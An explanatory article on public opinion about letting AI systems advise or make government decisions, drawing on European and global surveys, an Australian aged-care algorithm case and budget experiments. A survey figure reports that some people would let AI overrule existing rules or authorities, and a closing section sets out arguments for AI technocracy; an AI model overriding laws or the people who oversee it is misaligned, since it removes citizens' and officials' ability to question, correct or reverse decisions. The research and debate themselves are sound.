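# Public support for letting AI systems make government decisions

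## What it means to give state decisions to an AI system

Governments have used computers to handle taxes and benefits for decades, but pollsters only began asking in the late 2010s whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system should also advise ministers, hold seats in parliament or make decisions that politicians now make. In some polls, a third to a half of respondents would accept an AI system in a politician's place, while in others almost nobody would.

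Some of that spread probably arises because people mean different things by an AI system that "decides". The two main cases are delegation, where an AI system makes a decision in place of an official or elected representative, and assistance, where it informs or advises a person who still makes the decision.

### Levels of authority

Decisions also differ in weight. A rough scale, close to the one that König (2022), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, used for a survey in Germany, runs from paperwork up to the constitution:

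1. Routine administration. Finland's benefits agency, Kela, automatically refuses social assistance to applicants who have not sent in their bank statements, unless something else in the case rules out automatic processing.
2. Complex administrative decisions, which turn on a judgement about someone's circumstances. Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool takes the answers that an assessor enters about an older person and assigns one of eight levels of funding for care at home, as HelloCare (2025), a news site on aged care, describes it.
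3. Advice to ministries. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft federal safety regulations with Google's Gemini model.
4. Advice to legislators. Members of the European Parliament already draft amendments with chatbots, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament is building its own AI*, and the Parliament has been testing an official tool to replace the public ones.
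5. Decisions in place of politicians. In 2018, as König notes, an AI system ran for mayor in a Tokyo district, and Albania has since given one the title of minister.
6. Decisions about rights or the constitution. An example would be a system that settled whether a country permits abortion or same-sex marriage. Rymon (2025), in *Of the People, By the Algorithm*, a review of research on AI and representation, counts these among the questions that no computation can solve, because people bring incompatible values to them.

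In practice, governments mostly use AI in ways that delegate little decision-making. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, surveyed 36 of its members, not including the United States and Germany. Its report, *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), found that 31 of them used AI in internal processes, 27 in public services and only 13 to support policymaking. These figures are weak evidence of delegation, since they include chatbots that answer citizens' questions and software that helps officials write tenders.

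The size of a decision does not determine whether an AI system makes it or only assists. A Finnish refusal over missing bank statements is a small decision that is fully delegated, while a model that drafts an aviation rule assists with a large one. Both arrangements also occur in benefits administration. Norway's welfare agency, NAV, has a system that checks an application against the law, decides whether the applicant qualifies and writes the notice, though it hands some cases to a caseworker. In the United States, Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have bought software that assists by analysing food-assistance cases and flagging possible problems, according to Blake's Newsweek article *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*.

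Assistance can turn into delegation without anyone announcing it. One person who attended the Department of Transportation's demonstration told ProPublica that the presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing a regulation. Another employee came away thinking that the staff's job would be to proofread. Officials would still sign the rule. But Rymon reports from earlier legal research that people who supervise a machine tend to defer to it and approve its output unread, and that over time they lose the skill to do the task themselves. An arrangement therefore counts as assistance only if the person who signs has the time, knowledge and authority to refuse.

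### What accountability consists of

Worries about delegation are usually about accountability. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines the term more narrowly than people often use it, as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or an agency, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The actor has to explain and justify what it did. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, which range from a fine or a lost job to the forum blocking or amending the decision. Bovens insists that sanctions must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. For the same reason, he does not treat transparency as accountability, since an agency can publish everything without having to answer to any particular forum.

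When a decision is about one person, it helps to separate correcting the decision from punishing whoever made it. This gives four parts: explanation, questioning, reversal and sanction.

The Australian tool shows how each of them can weaken. Suppose an assessor visits a man of 85, concludes that he needs a high level of care and enters her answers, but the tool returns a lower level. Guidance from May 2025 let assessors adjust such a result, but since November 2025 they cannot. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing says that the tool is not AI, only a process that follows written rules. Whether it counts as AI makes only a limited difference to accountability. A model that had learned its own criteria from data would be harder to explain, but assessors would still be unable to adjust its results.

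The first problem is that the decision becomes harder to explain. The assessor can tell the man what she wrote down, but it is no longer her role to justify his classification. The department can point to the Aged Care Rules 2025, which outline the process, but HelloCare reports that critics and frontline workers call the tool a black box. The man may not be able to learn from a general rule why his falls counted for so little.

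He can question the assessor, who has no power over the result. At a Senate inquiry, Senator David Pocock asked officials what the assessors were for if they could not override the tool and their qualitative input did not count, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. By April 2026 the federal ombudsman had begun to examine complaints but was not investigating the algorithm itself, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). Only 11 of the 36 countries in the OECD survey audit AI systems after putting them into use, and 8 have a channel for citizens' feedback or complaints.

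Reversing a decision has become slower, because the assessor cannot correct the level on the spot and the man has to ask for a review. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that requests for review have risen nearly sixfold. The escalation pathway was added later and does not amount to a full human override. People can also keep a right of review while what it covers changes. Under a separate reform of Australian disability support, participants keep both internal review and appeal to a tribunal, but reviewers will no longer examine the individual supports in a plan, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning* (2026). The Human Technology Institute (2026), a research centre in Sydney, warned the Senate of "hidden limitations" on review in a bill that would automate some of the disability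 scheme's evaluative decisions.

That leaves the question of who can be sanctioned when the tool gets a case wrong. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department has attributed such errors to the human assessors. Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, told parliament in February 2026 that the algorithm relies on assessors' input and does not replace it (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). This is partly fair, since bad answers will produce bad classifications. But an assessor who answered every question correctly and still disagrees with the result cannot fairly be blamed for it, and nobody can dismiss or fine an algorithm.

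A system is unaccountable, in the strict sense, if the people affected cannot effectively question or overturn its decisions and no identifiable person answers for them. The Australian tool does not quite fit this definition, because a minister had authority over it. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that by early July 2026 the Senate had passed a bill for a human override, despite the governing party voting against it, and Rae had promised a form of human oversight of his own design. Politicians thus restored accountability for the system as a whole after eight months. Whether this could happen at the fifth and sixth levels of the scale is in doubt, because there the system would replace the people who forced the change.

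### Who controls the system

Every AI system that makes state decisions has controllers, the people who choose its goals, data, instructions and updates. The phrase "the algorithm decided" omits them. *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms*, in Pearls and Irritations, points out that public servants designed Australia's aged care algorithm. *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*, in The Nightly, reports that the government chose to remove the override as part of its 2024–25 budget.

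The goal is the most political of these choices. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, remark that there is no established science for choosing which goal a government should optimise for. Someone has to decide whether a care tool should minimise hospital admissions, keep to a budget or treat similar cases alike, and then turn that aim into numbers. Rymon treats this translation as a point where political actors can make a system serve their own ends while it still appears neutral and expert. Data raise a similar problem because a tool cannot consider a circumstance that its designers never asked about. The operator of a language model such as Gemini can also write standing instructions that shape every answer. An update can change later decisions even if the law and the applicants stay the same.

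Control over an AI system that makes state decisions differs from ordinary authority over officials, at least in degree. A minister who wanted thousands of assessors to be stingier would have to tell them so, and some would object, some would talk to journalists, and some would quietly carry on as before. If the assessments are made by software, only the few people who install a new threshold have to agree to it, and it applies to every case from the same day. Delegating decisions to a system therefore gives power to whoever can alter it, including people who hold no public office.

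Some of those people work for companies. The OECD finds that governments rely on commercial products such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT, and on "open-weight" models, which a government can download and run on its own machines. Running a model in-house gives the state more control over data and makes it less dependent on one supplier, but the model still reflects the choices its developer made in training. The European Parliament's tool uses some models that run within the Parliament's own systems and others that American companies host outside them, The Next Web reports.

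### Three kinds of legitimacy

People might accept the decisions of an AI system, or of any government, on three grounds that political scientists who study the European Union distinguish. Schmidt (2019) sets them out in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* Input legitimacy comes from citizens having a say, through elections and public debate, and from governments responding to them. Output legitimacy comes from policies that solve problems and serve the common good. Throughput legitimacy, which Schmidt added to the two older grounds, comes from the quality of the process in between, including whether it is competent, open and accountable.

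Results, participation and procedure do not substitute for one another freely. In Schmidt's account, good results can make up for weak participation, and strong participation can legitimate a policy that works badly. Good procedure cannot make up for the lack of either, but bad procedure can damage both. Her example is the European Commission under Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999 over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting. The scandal overshadowed the Commission's achievements and also gave its opponents a democratic argument against it.

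The case for delegation to AI rests mostly on output. If a system produced better decisions, Schmidt's trade-off would allow those results to offset some loss of citizens' say. König, drawing on the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, objects that an AI system optimises for goals fixed beforehand, whereas much of democratic politics consists of deciding what the goals should be and later reconsidering them. One answer is to let voters and parliaments set the goals and have the system only carry them out. This suits a housing allowance better than abortion law, because a housing allowance has a stable aim and many similar cases. Schmidt's asymmetry also limits what safeguards can do, since audits and appeals improve throughput but would not on their own restore a say that citizens had lost.

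A decision can be called legitimate because it deserves acceptance by some standard of democracy or fairness, or because people in fact accept it. Surveys measure acceptance, so finding that most people are willing to delegate state decisions to an AI system would not show that delegation meets such a standard.

### The views in dispute

There are five main views in the debate, and a person could hold several of them at once. Some researchers and pollsters conclude that many citizens are ready to delegate decisions to AI systems, even decisions that politicians now make. Others conclude that citizens want only assistance, and that support falls away once the system has the final say. A third view is that AI systems would govern better than politicians do, so delegation would be worthwhile regardless of poll results. Others fear that a leader, party or company that controls the system could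 cite public approval while taking decisions out of everyone else's reach. Sceptics think that public opinion matters little, because ministers, senior officials and suppliers decide what to automate. The removal of the Australian override fits this last view well, since it was a budget measure that few voters are likely to have noticed, but the minister's retreat after hundreds of complaints and a defeat in the Senate is harder to reconcile with it.

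## The view that many citizens are ready to hand over authority

People who hold this view argue that many citizens think politicians do not act in their interest, and that many now use chatbots they trust to act in their interest. Someone who believes both things has a good reason to let an AI system decide. Holders of this view therefore take polls at face value when a third or a half of respondents say they would accept an AI system in a politician's place.

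Diego Rubio, who directed the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Madrid, interpreted the centre's 2019 survey in roughly this way. In the press release, *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*, he attributed the results to growing mistrust of governments and politicians and said that they challenged "the very notion of popular sovereignty". Oscar Jonsson, who worked on the centre's 2021 survey, gave a more everyday explanation. He told CNBC, in a story that NBC Washington carried, that the result was not that surprising given how few people know their member of parliament or what that member is doing. On this account, voters who have never dealt with their representative give up little if software replaces that person.

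### The European surveys

IE University's *European Tech Insights 2019* (2019) surveyed 2,576 adults in eight European countries, all from a SurveyMonkey online panel. It asked how they felt about "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of the country". A quarter were somewhat or totally in favour. Respondents with university degrees were at least as favourable as the rest, which counts against the idea that only people who know little would agree. The press release reported that one in four would "prefer" AI to make such decisions, but the survey question did not ask respondents to choose between AI and politicians.

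About 70 per cent of the same respondents also supported each of several government measures against automation, such as a limit on the number of jobs a business could give to machines. Rubio and his co-author Carlos Lastra called this a paradox, because people who were disillusioned with governments were asking those governments to protect them from technology.

A year later the centre asked people about a much more specific proposal. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2020* (2020) described "digital avatars", AI systems that would use a citizen's emails, browsing history and social networks to work out her political views, then vote for her in parliament instead of a politician. Among Europeans, 23 per cent were excited by this and 77 per cent were worried. In China 61 per cent were excited.

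The best-known figure comes from IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021), which surveyed 2,769 adults in nine European countries, China and the United States in January 2021, using online panels recruited by Netquest and its affiliates. Respondents could say they were strongly or somewhat in favour of, or strongly or somewhat against, "reducing the number of national parliamentarians in your country" and giving the seats to an AI algorithm that "would have access to your data to maximise your interests". There was no "don't know" option. In Europe 51 per cent were in favour, though only 16 per cent strongly. In China 75 per cent were in favour, and in the United States 60 per cent were against.

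Younger adults were more supportive. More than 60 per cent of Europeans aged 25 to 34 supported the idea, as did 56 per cent of those aged 35 to 44, while most people over 55 opposed it. Views varied even more by country, from 66 per cent in favour in Spain to 69 per cent against in the United Kingdom. With roughly 250 respondents per country, the gap between Spain and the United Kingdom is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the three-point gap between Italy and Estonia could easily be.

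IE University's press release, *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, again claimed more than the survey question supported. Respondents could support a smaller parliament with some seats given to an algorithm without agreeing to replace all of its members.

The centre has not repeated the 2021 question in its more recent rounds. The closest question is in IE University's *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024), which described an app that uses a person's political opinions to suggest candidates and asked whether people would trust it to vote for them. About 21 per cent said they would. The figure was 35 per cent among people aged 18 to 24, 9 per cent among those aged 65 and over, and 5 per cent in a small sample of public servants.

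| Percentage in favour | 2019: let an AI make important decisions | 2021: give some parliamentary seats to an algorithm | 2024: trust an AI app to vote for you |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 26 | 66 | 10.5 |
| Italy | 28 | 59 | 16.4 |
| Estonia | – | 56 | 22.0 |
| Poland | – | 55 | 33.1 |
| France | 25 | 52 | 13.4 |
| Sweden | – | 47 | 26.1 |
| Germany | 31 | 46 | 21.0 |
| Netherlands | 43 | 44 | 30.2 |
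| United Kingdom | 31 | 31 | 7.0 |
| Romania | – | – | 31.4 |
| Ireland | 29 | – | – |
| Portugal | 19 | – | – |
| Europe overall | 25 | 51 | 21.2 |

The doubling of support between the first two columns is weak evidence of a trend, because the questions, the panels and some of the countries changed in those two years, and British and Dutch support hardly moved. The order of the countries is also unstable. Spain came first of nine in 2021 and ninth of ten in 2024. The Netherlands led in 2019, came second to last in 2021 and was near the top again in 2024. If Spaniards had a settled wish to hand over authority, Spain's rank should have changed less when the question changed.

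Someone who holds the view could reply that the 2024 question was about handing over one's own vote. A Spaniard who is fed up with parliament might want fewer politicians in it and still refuse to let an app cast her vote. This is plausible and fits Jonsson's explanation, but it also means that the 51 per cent reflects people's opinion of parliamentarians at least as much as their opinion of AI.

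Another result from 2021 supports the same conclusion. IE University told respondents that AI can make decisions "with accuracy often surpassing humans" and asked whether they would rather have a human or an AI decide certain matters that affected them. Only 30 per cent of Europeans chose the AI for their welfare payments, and about a third for a work visa. More people supported giving AI seats in the legislature, though one would expect them to be more willing to delegate a benefit claim. Part of the difference must come from the format, because it is easier to approve of a proposal than to pick AI over a person. The rest may depend on whom the AI would replace, since people who think little of politicians may think better of the official who handles their claim.

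The survey also asked what would most improve people's belief in democracy. Europeans ranked ending corruption first and electing a strong leader last. The first result supports the view in one respect, since an algorithm cannot take bribes, and in 2020 the centre had itself mentioned less corruption as a potential benefit of the avatars. But the people who run an algorithm can still be corrupt, and the question about parliamentary seats did not mention them. The low ranking of a strong leader suggests that few of these respondents wanted one person to take charge.

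The more recent rounds give the view less support. In 2024, 59 per cent of Europeans were comfortable with AI determining who gets welfare and how much, but only 12 per cent wanted that to be fully automatic. When IE University asked whether governments should get citizens' approval before using AI in public services of this kind, 86.5 per cent said yes. So most people who would accept these systems also want to be asked first, which is not a wish to do without politics. In October 2025 the centre surveyed 3,010 adults in ten countries for IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025). Although one question was about bosses rather than governments, 90 per cent preferred a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes to an AI boss that makes none.

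### Trust in chatbots

The European surveys of 2019 to 2021 all predate ChatGPT, so their respondents were mostly judging something they had never used. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that collects public views on AI, has asked people who have used chatbots. Its Global Dialogues question about a thousand people per round through an online platform that uses AI to run the discussion. The *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds, with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries.

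According to the index, 58 per cent of respondents trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Chatbots also rank above civil servants, corporations and faith leaders, and below only family doctors and public research institutions. These results are the best evidence for the view's starting point, which is that many citizens trust chatbots more than the people they elect, whatever they think about algorithms in parliament.

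Fewer respondents, 37 per cent, agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*. So at least a fifth of respondents trust a chatbot more than their representatives without agreeing that AI could make better decisions for them.

The two figures sometimes get mixed up. *Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of the year, attaches the 58 per cent to the question about better decisions, which is almost certainly a slip. Zarinah Agnew, the organisation's research director, gives 37 per cent for that question, and a later post by the organisation gives 36.6 per cent. The mistake turns a minority into a majority on the question the view depends on.

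The same review reports the most radical figure, that 28 per cent agreed AI should overrule existing rules or authorities when its calculations point to a better result. This figure also calls for some caution, because the review gets the other number wrong and counts more than 10,000 participants in six dialogues, where the index has 6,000 in seven. If the figure is right, it is remarkable, because anyone who agrees accepts that a calculation can override the law. That goes well beyond giving an algorithm a few seats in a parliament that still has to vote.

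Support may also be growing. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that the share of people who agreed that AI could make better decisions for them rose slightly with each survey round between March and August 2025. But with three rounds and samples of about a thousand, the rise could be due to chance.

### Trust in the product and distrust of the company

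The strongest evidence against this view comes from the same dialogues, in which respondents trusted AI chatbots more than the companies that make them. Agnew reports that 56.6 per cent trust the chatbots and 15.5 per cent distrust them, while 34.6 per cent trust the companies and 36.9 per cent distrust them. The index shows almost the same gap, with 55 per cent trusting chatbots and about 34 per cent trusting the companies. The organisation asked whether chatbots act in people's best interests, but whether companies do what is right. That difference in wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than twenty points that appeared in three separate rounds.

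IE University's respondents showed a similar split in 2021. Fifty-one per cent of Europeans favoured giving parliamentary seats to an algorithm, but 42 per cent wanted governments to limit or even reduce the size of Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon, and 34 per cent wanted governments to support their growth.

A person can consistently hold both opinions. A woman may believe that an AI company is willing to misuse her data and still trust its chatbot to help with a tenancy dispute, because she can leave if the help is bad and the company would lose a customer. If the same company's model held seats in parliament, she could not switch to a competitor, and the paying customer would be the state. Her good experience with the tenancy dispute would be little evidence of how the model would behave when the company or the government had something to gain from its decisions.

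Trust in a personal assistant also doesn't carry over to public decisions for a simpler reason. A chatbot helping a tenant serves one person's interests, whereas a parliament voting on rents has to choose between tenants and landlords. The wording of the 2021 survey question obscured this choice by offering every respondent an algorithm that would maximise "your interests". No system could do that for both sides of a rent bill. Somebody has to decide how much weight each side gets, and whoever controls the system would either make that decision or carry it out.

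People who hold this view are therefore comparing politicians, whom they judge along with their parties, donors and ambitions, with an AI system that seems to belong to nobody. Neither the 2021 question nor the statement about better decisions said which company or ministry would run the system. If respondents had to imagine a named company in charge, some of the 51 or 37 per cent would probably change their minds, because few people trust such companies, though a system run by a public body they respect might get more support. A company that voters would never trust with public authority in its own name might also gain some of that authority through a product they like.

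The Collective Intelligence Project, which produced the figures, warns that the gap complicates forms of accountability that rely on overseeing institutions. In its snapshot of trust, it also asks who will control the AI that influences people's decisions. It does not conclude that people want to hand over power. In a later post, it uses the term "democratic surrender" for arrangements in which AI fully replaces human decision-making, and reports that people consistently reject them, especially when the stakes are high.

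## The view that citizens want AI to assist and not to decide

People who hold this view accept that many citizens trust chatbots and think little of the politicians they elect, but deny that these citizens want an AI system to have the final say. They say support looks high when a survey question doesn't make clear who would decide, and that most of it disappears when the question makes clear that no person would make the decision.

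Research on other uses of AI shows a similar pattern. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, describes people as more supportive where AI seems to add to human ability, as in medical diagnosis, and more sceptical where it seems to replace judgement. Pew Research Center (2025) found that most Americans are open to AI helping with everyday tasks, but most also want more control over its role in their lives. In Britain, the innovation charity Nesta found that 34 per cent of people opposed AI in social care and 29 per cent supported it. Yet 83 per cent of participants in its deliberative research felt positive about social workers using a particular note-taking tool. Those participants had learned more about the tool than an ordinary respondent would, so its modest role may explain only part of the difference.

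### Round 9 of the Global Dialogues

The strongest figures for this view come from the Collective Intelligence Project, which in 2026 surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI and democracy. When asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, 49.7 per cent chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide, and only 3.7 per cent chose an AI that decides on their behalf. While 38 per cent thought people should use AI to find common ground whenever it might help, only 13.5 per cent would base new policies or rules on the common ground it found.

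CIP also asked respondents to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even then, 70.6 per cent said it should never set a criminal sentence and 65.8 per cent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. If people opposed delegation mainly because they feared mistakes, this assumption should have removed much of their opposition. Some respondents probably still doubted the AI's accuracy despite being asked to assume it. But at least 45 per cent of every demographic group also agreed that humans should make the decisions because humans live with the consequences and the AI does not, which is a reason unrelated to accuracy. This objection concerns input legitimacy, so better output would not resolve it.

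Many of these respondents were open to help from AI. For decisions about local taxes and spending, 47.8 per cent wanted help from an AI and 28 per cent wanted it from a person. The gap was almost as large for everyday administrative decisions. And 77.2 per cent said they would be more likely to take part in a community decision if they had an AI report on how it would affect their household.

CIP recruited its respondents through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 67 per cent of them were under 35. It warns that the dialogue is not a nationally representative poll. But the bias towards young people who spend a lot of time online probably strengthens the evidence for the view. Younger people were keener on delegation in IE University's surveys, yet CIP's respondents mostly rejected it.

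The 3.7 per cent who chose the AI are still less damaging to the case for delegation than they look. Only 8.4 per cent of respondents chose a human who would decide on their behalf, as councillors and members of parliament do, and this does not mean that over 90 per cent of people want to abolish parliaments. The question let people choose to decide for themselves, and most people like that idea when it takes up none of their time. Among the 12 per cent who would leave the decision to someone else, about three in ten preferred the AI. That is fewer than 140 people, but the share is close to the quarter of Europeans who told IE University in 2019 that they favoured letting an AI make important decisions about their country.

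Support for delegation was also higher for narrower tasks. A third of respondents would rather have an AI apply existing rules and give a quick answer than attend a longer meeting in person. In that case the AI is making the decision, even if someone else wrote the rules.

### Why people can think AI decides better and still not want it to decide

These results seem to conflict with CIP's finding that 36.6 per cent of people agreed AI could make better decisions for them than their representatives. If the same share of Round 9 respondents agreed, about nine in ten of those who did so did not choose an AI decision-maker as their preferred arrangement.

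Both answers can be sincere. Suppose a town has to choose between repairing its swimming pool and extending a bus route. A resident may expect a chatbot to weigh the costs better than a councillor who owes a favour to a builder. She may still want to tell the council that her father cannot get to hospital without the bus, and to vote against anyone who ignores her. She can hold both opinions because who is most competent to decide is a separate question from who should have the authority. Similarly, patients can believe that a surgeon knows best and still expect her to ask for their consent.

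Respondents could also compare AI with different people in the two questions. Someone with a very low opinion of her representatives needs only modest confidence in AI to agree that it could do better than them. When CIP asked about community decisions, she could compare the AI with herself.

Just mentioning AI may also make people more critical of human decision-makers. Florian Stoeckel and his colleagues asked people how likely AI systems and human recruiters were to discriminate against them in public-sector hiring, and randomised the order of the questions. In the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*, Stoeckel says that people may start to question human decisions once they can imagine AI as an alternative. If the same happens with politicians, some of the 36.6 per cent were expressing dissatisfaction with their representatives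 more than confidence in AI. But hiring is very different from legislation, so this is only a plausible guess.

### Human control in the United States

Most of the surveys so far used online panels of volunteers, but the AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with a research institute at the University of Chicago, used a panel recruited by random sampling. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on the center's poll of 2,140 US adults in late September 2026. About 8 in 10 said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on human control, although 76 per cent of Democrats and only 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly.

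The poll is good evidence about what Americans think, but its question was not about government decisions. Some respondents may have been thinking of AI that escapes from its makers. A truck driver from Minnesota, asked about the poll's subject, brought up the film *Terminator*. A person could also want human control and still favour delegation, since a legislature that can switch off an automated tax assessor still controls it. The question also didn't specify which humans should be in charge, and 39 per cent of respondents trusted neither party to handle AI well. The poll is therefore strong evidence that the public opposes AI systems nobody can stop, but only weak evidence that it opposes delegating decisions that people could later take back.

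In a survey of the UK and Japan, 80 per cent of British respondents opposed letting AI or robots make political decisions instead of MPs, according to Pressat's *As the UK government expands its use of AI*.

A little evidence also comes from real elections. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis on AI agents that represent voters, notes that AI candidates have attracted press coverage but few votes. The "AI mayor" candidate in Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, received 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022. Fringe candidates of every kind lose elections, so this shows little about AI in particular, but the candidate does not seem to have built a lasting following.

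### An experiment with the European budget

A survey experiment can show whether people object to AI itself or to AI having the final say. *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) reports an experiment from April 2019 in which 572 members of a German volunteer panel each read one of three descriptions of how the EU sets its annual budget. Everyone saw the same pie chart of spending, so only the process differed.

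In the first description, the European Commission drafts the budget, and governments and the European Parliament debate it and can change it. In the second, an AI system at the European Court of Auditors calculates the "optimal" distribution in a few hours, and politicians then debate it and can change it as before. In the third, the AI system makes the same calculation, the auditors check it, and the Commission's president and budget commissioner sign it.

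| Average rating, from 1 (low) to 5 (high) | Politicians draft and debate | AI drafts, politicians debate | AI drafts, officials sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens have a say | 1.90 | 1.66 | 1.45 |
| The process is fair and appropriate | 2.92 | 2.84 | 2.55 |
| The budget will achieve its goals | 3.37 | 3.31 | 3.18 |
| I accept the decision | 3.15 | 3.12 | 2.67 |

People rated the process with an AI draft and a political debate about as highly as the existing one, except that they thought citizens had less of a say. They rated the version without a debate lower than the existing process on all four measures. They even thought the same budget was less likely to achieve its goals when nobody had debated it.

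The results support the view, but the gaps are small, all under half a point. It is also hard to tell how much of the effect came from AI, because the third description removed the Parliament as well as giving the calculation to a machine. Starke and Lünich did not test a version in which human economists drew up the budget and the same two officials signed it, which people might have disliked just as much.

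*With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026), a later study by the same researchers, tested assistance in a more realistic case. It surveyed 1,205 Germans in the summer of 2022, with quotas for age, gender and education. Some read that a citizens' council would propose sites for wind turbines, and others that an AI system would propose them using technical data and information on local acceptance. In both versions a regional authority gave the final approval. Respondents thought citizens had slightly more of a say with the council, but the two versions did not differ detectably in how fair respondents found the process or how well they thought it would work. Telling some respondents that energy had become a weapon in an economic conflict did not change how acceptable they found the AI version.

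That result is more favourable to AI than answers to a general question would be. Lünich and colleagues cite a German survey in which only about 15 per cent favoured using AI in political decisions. People who dislike the general idea may not strongly object to a specific proposal that an authority can reject. But the experiment's respondents saw only a modest difference in the role of technology between the two versions, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

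### What a quarter of the decision would mean

In three studies reported in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?*, Haesevoets and colleagues (2024) asked British respondents recruited through Prolific how much weight AI should have in such decisions. The respondents wanted AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts, and preferred it to give advice. They considered it more suitable for decisions with little ideological content. Gudiño-Rosero reports that more than 60 per cent would still approve of an arrangement that gave AI 25 per cent of the weight and politicians 75 per cent.

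The effect of a 25 per cent weight depends on the rule used to apply it. For a sum of money, the rule could be a weighted average. If politicians want to spend €100 million on flood defences and the AI system recommends €140 million, the average is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 140, or €110 million. Politicians who saw the recommendation first could cancel its effect by asking for about €87 million, which would bring the average back to €100 million.

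For a yes-or-no decision, the AI system could have 25 of the 100 votes in a parliament, with politicians holding the other 75. A bill needs 51 votes to pass, so it would need the votes of 26 politicians (35 per cent) if the system supported it and 51 (68 per cent) if the system opposed it. The system would never outvote politicians who all agreed, but it would decide most votes in a closely divided parliament. Whoever controlled the system would have as much power as a party with 25 members who always voted together.

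Many of the people who accepted the 25 per cent probably had neither rule in mind. Respondents in the same research preferred AI as an adviser, so these people may have meant that politicians should take its recommendations seriously and then do as they think best. An adviser's influence depends on how often it changes politicians' minds, not on a fixed weight.

### How assistance becomes delegation

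The main reply to this view is that officials could nearly always follow an AI system's advice, which would in effect let the system decide, even if the public had asked only for assistance and the law had not changed.

This could happen in a benefits office, for example. A caseworker with 60 files to finish in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. She can accept the system's recommendation with one click, but has to write down her reasons if she rejects it. She can also blame the system if she accepts a wrong recommendation, whereas wrongly rejecting one is her own mistake. Her managers may notice that staff agree with nearly every recommendation and decide that the office needs fewer caseworkers, which leaves the rest with even less time per file.

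Experiments give less support to the idea that people simply trust computers too much. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) tested for "automation bias", the tendency to rely on an algorithm's advice despite warning signs. They did not find it in three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm no more readily than a human expert. But participants in an experiment have no backlog or manager, so if the pressure to follow an algorithm comes from workload and blame, such an experiment would not detect it, and training officials to be sceptical would do little to relieve it.

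The change can be gradual, as one US Department of Transportation employee expected, or abrupt, as when Australia stopped its aged care assessors from adjusting the algorithm's results. Measuring it would require data on how often officials overrule the system over several years, which neither case provides.

The budget experiment suggests that people would object if they knew an official had done little more than approve an AI system's decision. In the version respondents liked least, humans still checked the AI system's budget and signed it, so an official formally made the final decision. Respondents still saw a smaller role for politicians in this version than in the one with a debate, and they were less willing to accept the result. They could tell the difference because Starke and Lünich had described each step to them. Someone who receives a letter from a benefits office cannot tell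 from the official's name at the bottom how much time that official spent on the case.

Citizens may also hand more of their own role in politics to AI without intending to. In Round 9, 30.6 per cent were comfortable with an AI generating their arguments and 26.6 per cent with it representing those arguments, but only 9.5 per cent would send it to a meeting in their place. CIP suspects that attitudes to assistance and delegation may change over time and warns that surrender could become the default.

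Familiarity alone may not have that effect. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv randomly assigned more than 1,500 workers to either a human manager or an algorithmic one and surveyed them weeks later. The experience had little impact on their views about AI in government decisions, but factual information about the technology could change those views considerably, according to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026). People who use AI every day could therefore still want officials to decide, even where officials have largely stopped deciding.

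## Whether AI decisions would improve government

AI systems might govern better than politicians do, even if most citizens don't want them to govern. Lechterman (2025), a philosopher at IE University, points out in *Could AI replace politicians?* that few people have argued outright for giving machines all political power. But several writers have defended giving them a large part of it.

One of the fullest defences is Sætra's *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2020), which rests on three premises. The first is that a society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, and that the first purpose of politics is to find out what those values are. The second is that society should then carry out whichever policies do best by that standard. The third is that AI is better than people at finding and enacting those policies in certain areas, such as engineering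 and macroeconomics. If all three are true, AI should have the power to make policy in those areas. Sætra assumed the third premise for the sake of argument and did not think that the AI of 2020 could take on this role.

Sætra asks readers to imagine a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. A society gives the box its goals and constraints, and in rigorous tests the box makes much better policies than human experts, though nobody can work out how. He would let such a box make policy, but he is more cautious about real AI systems because people with their own interests build them.

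### What defenders expect AI to do better

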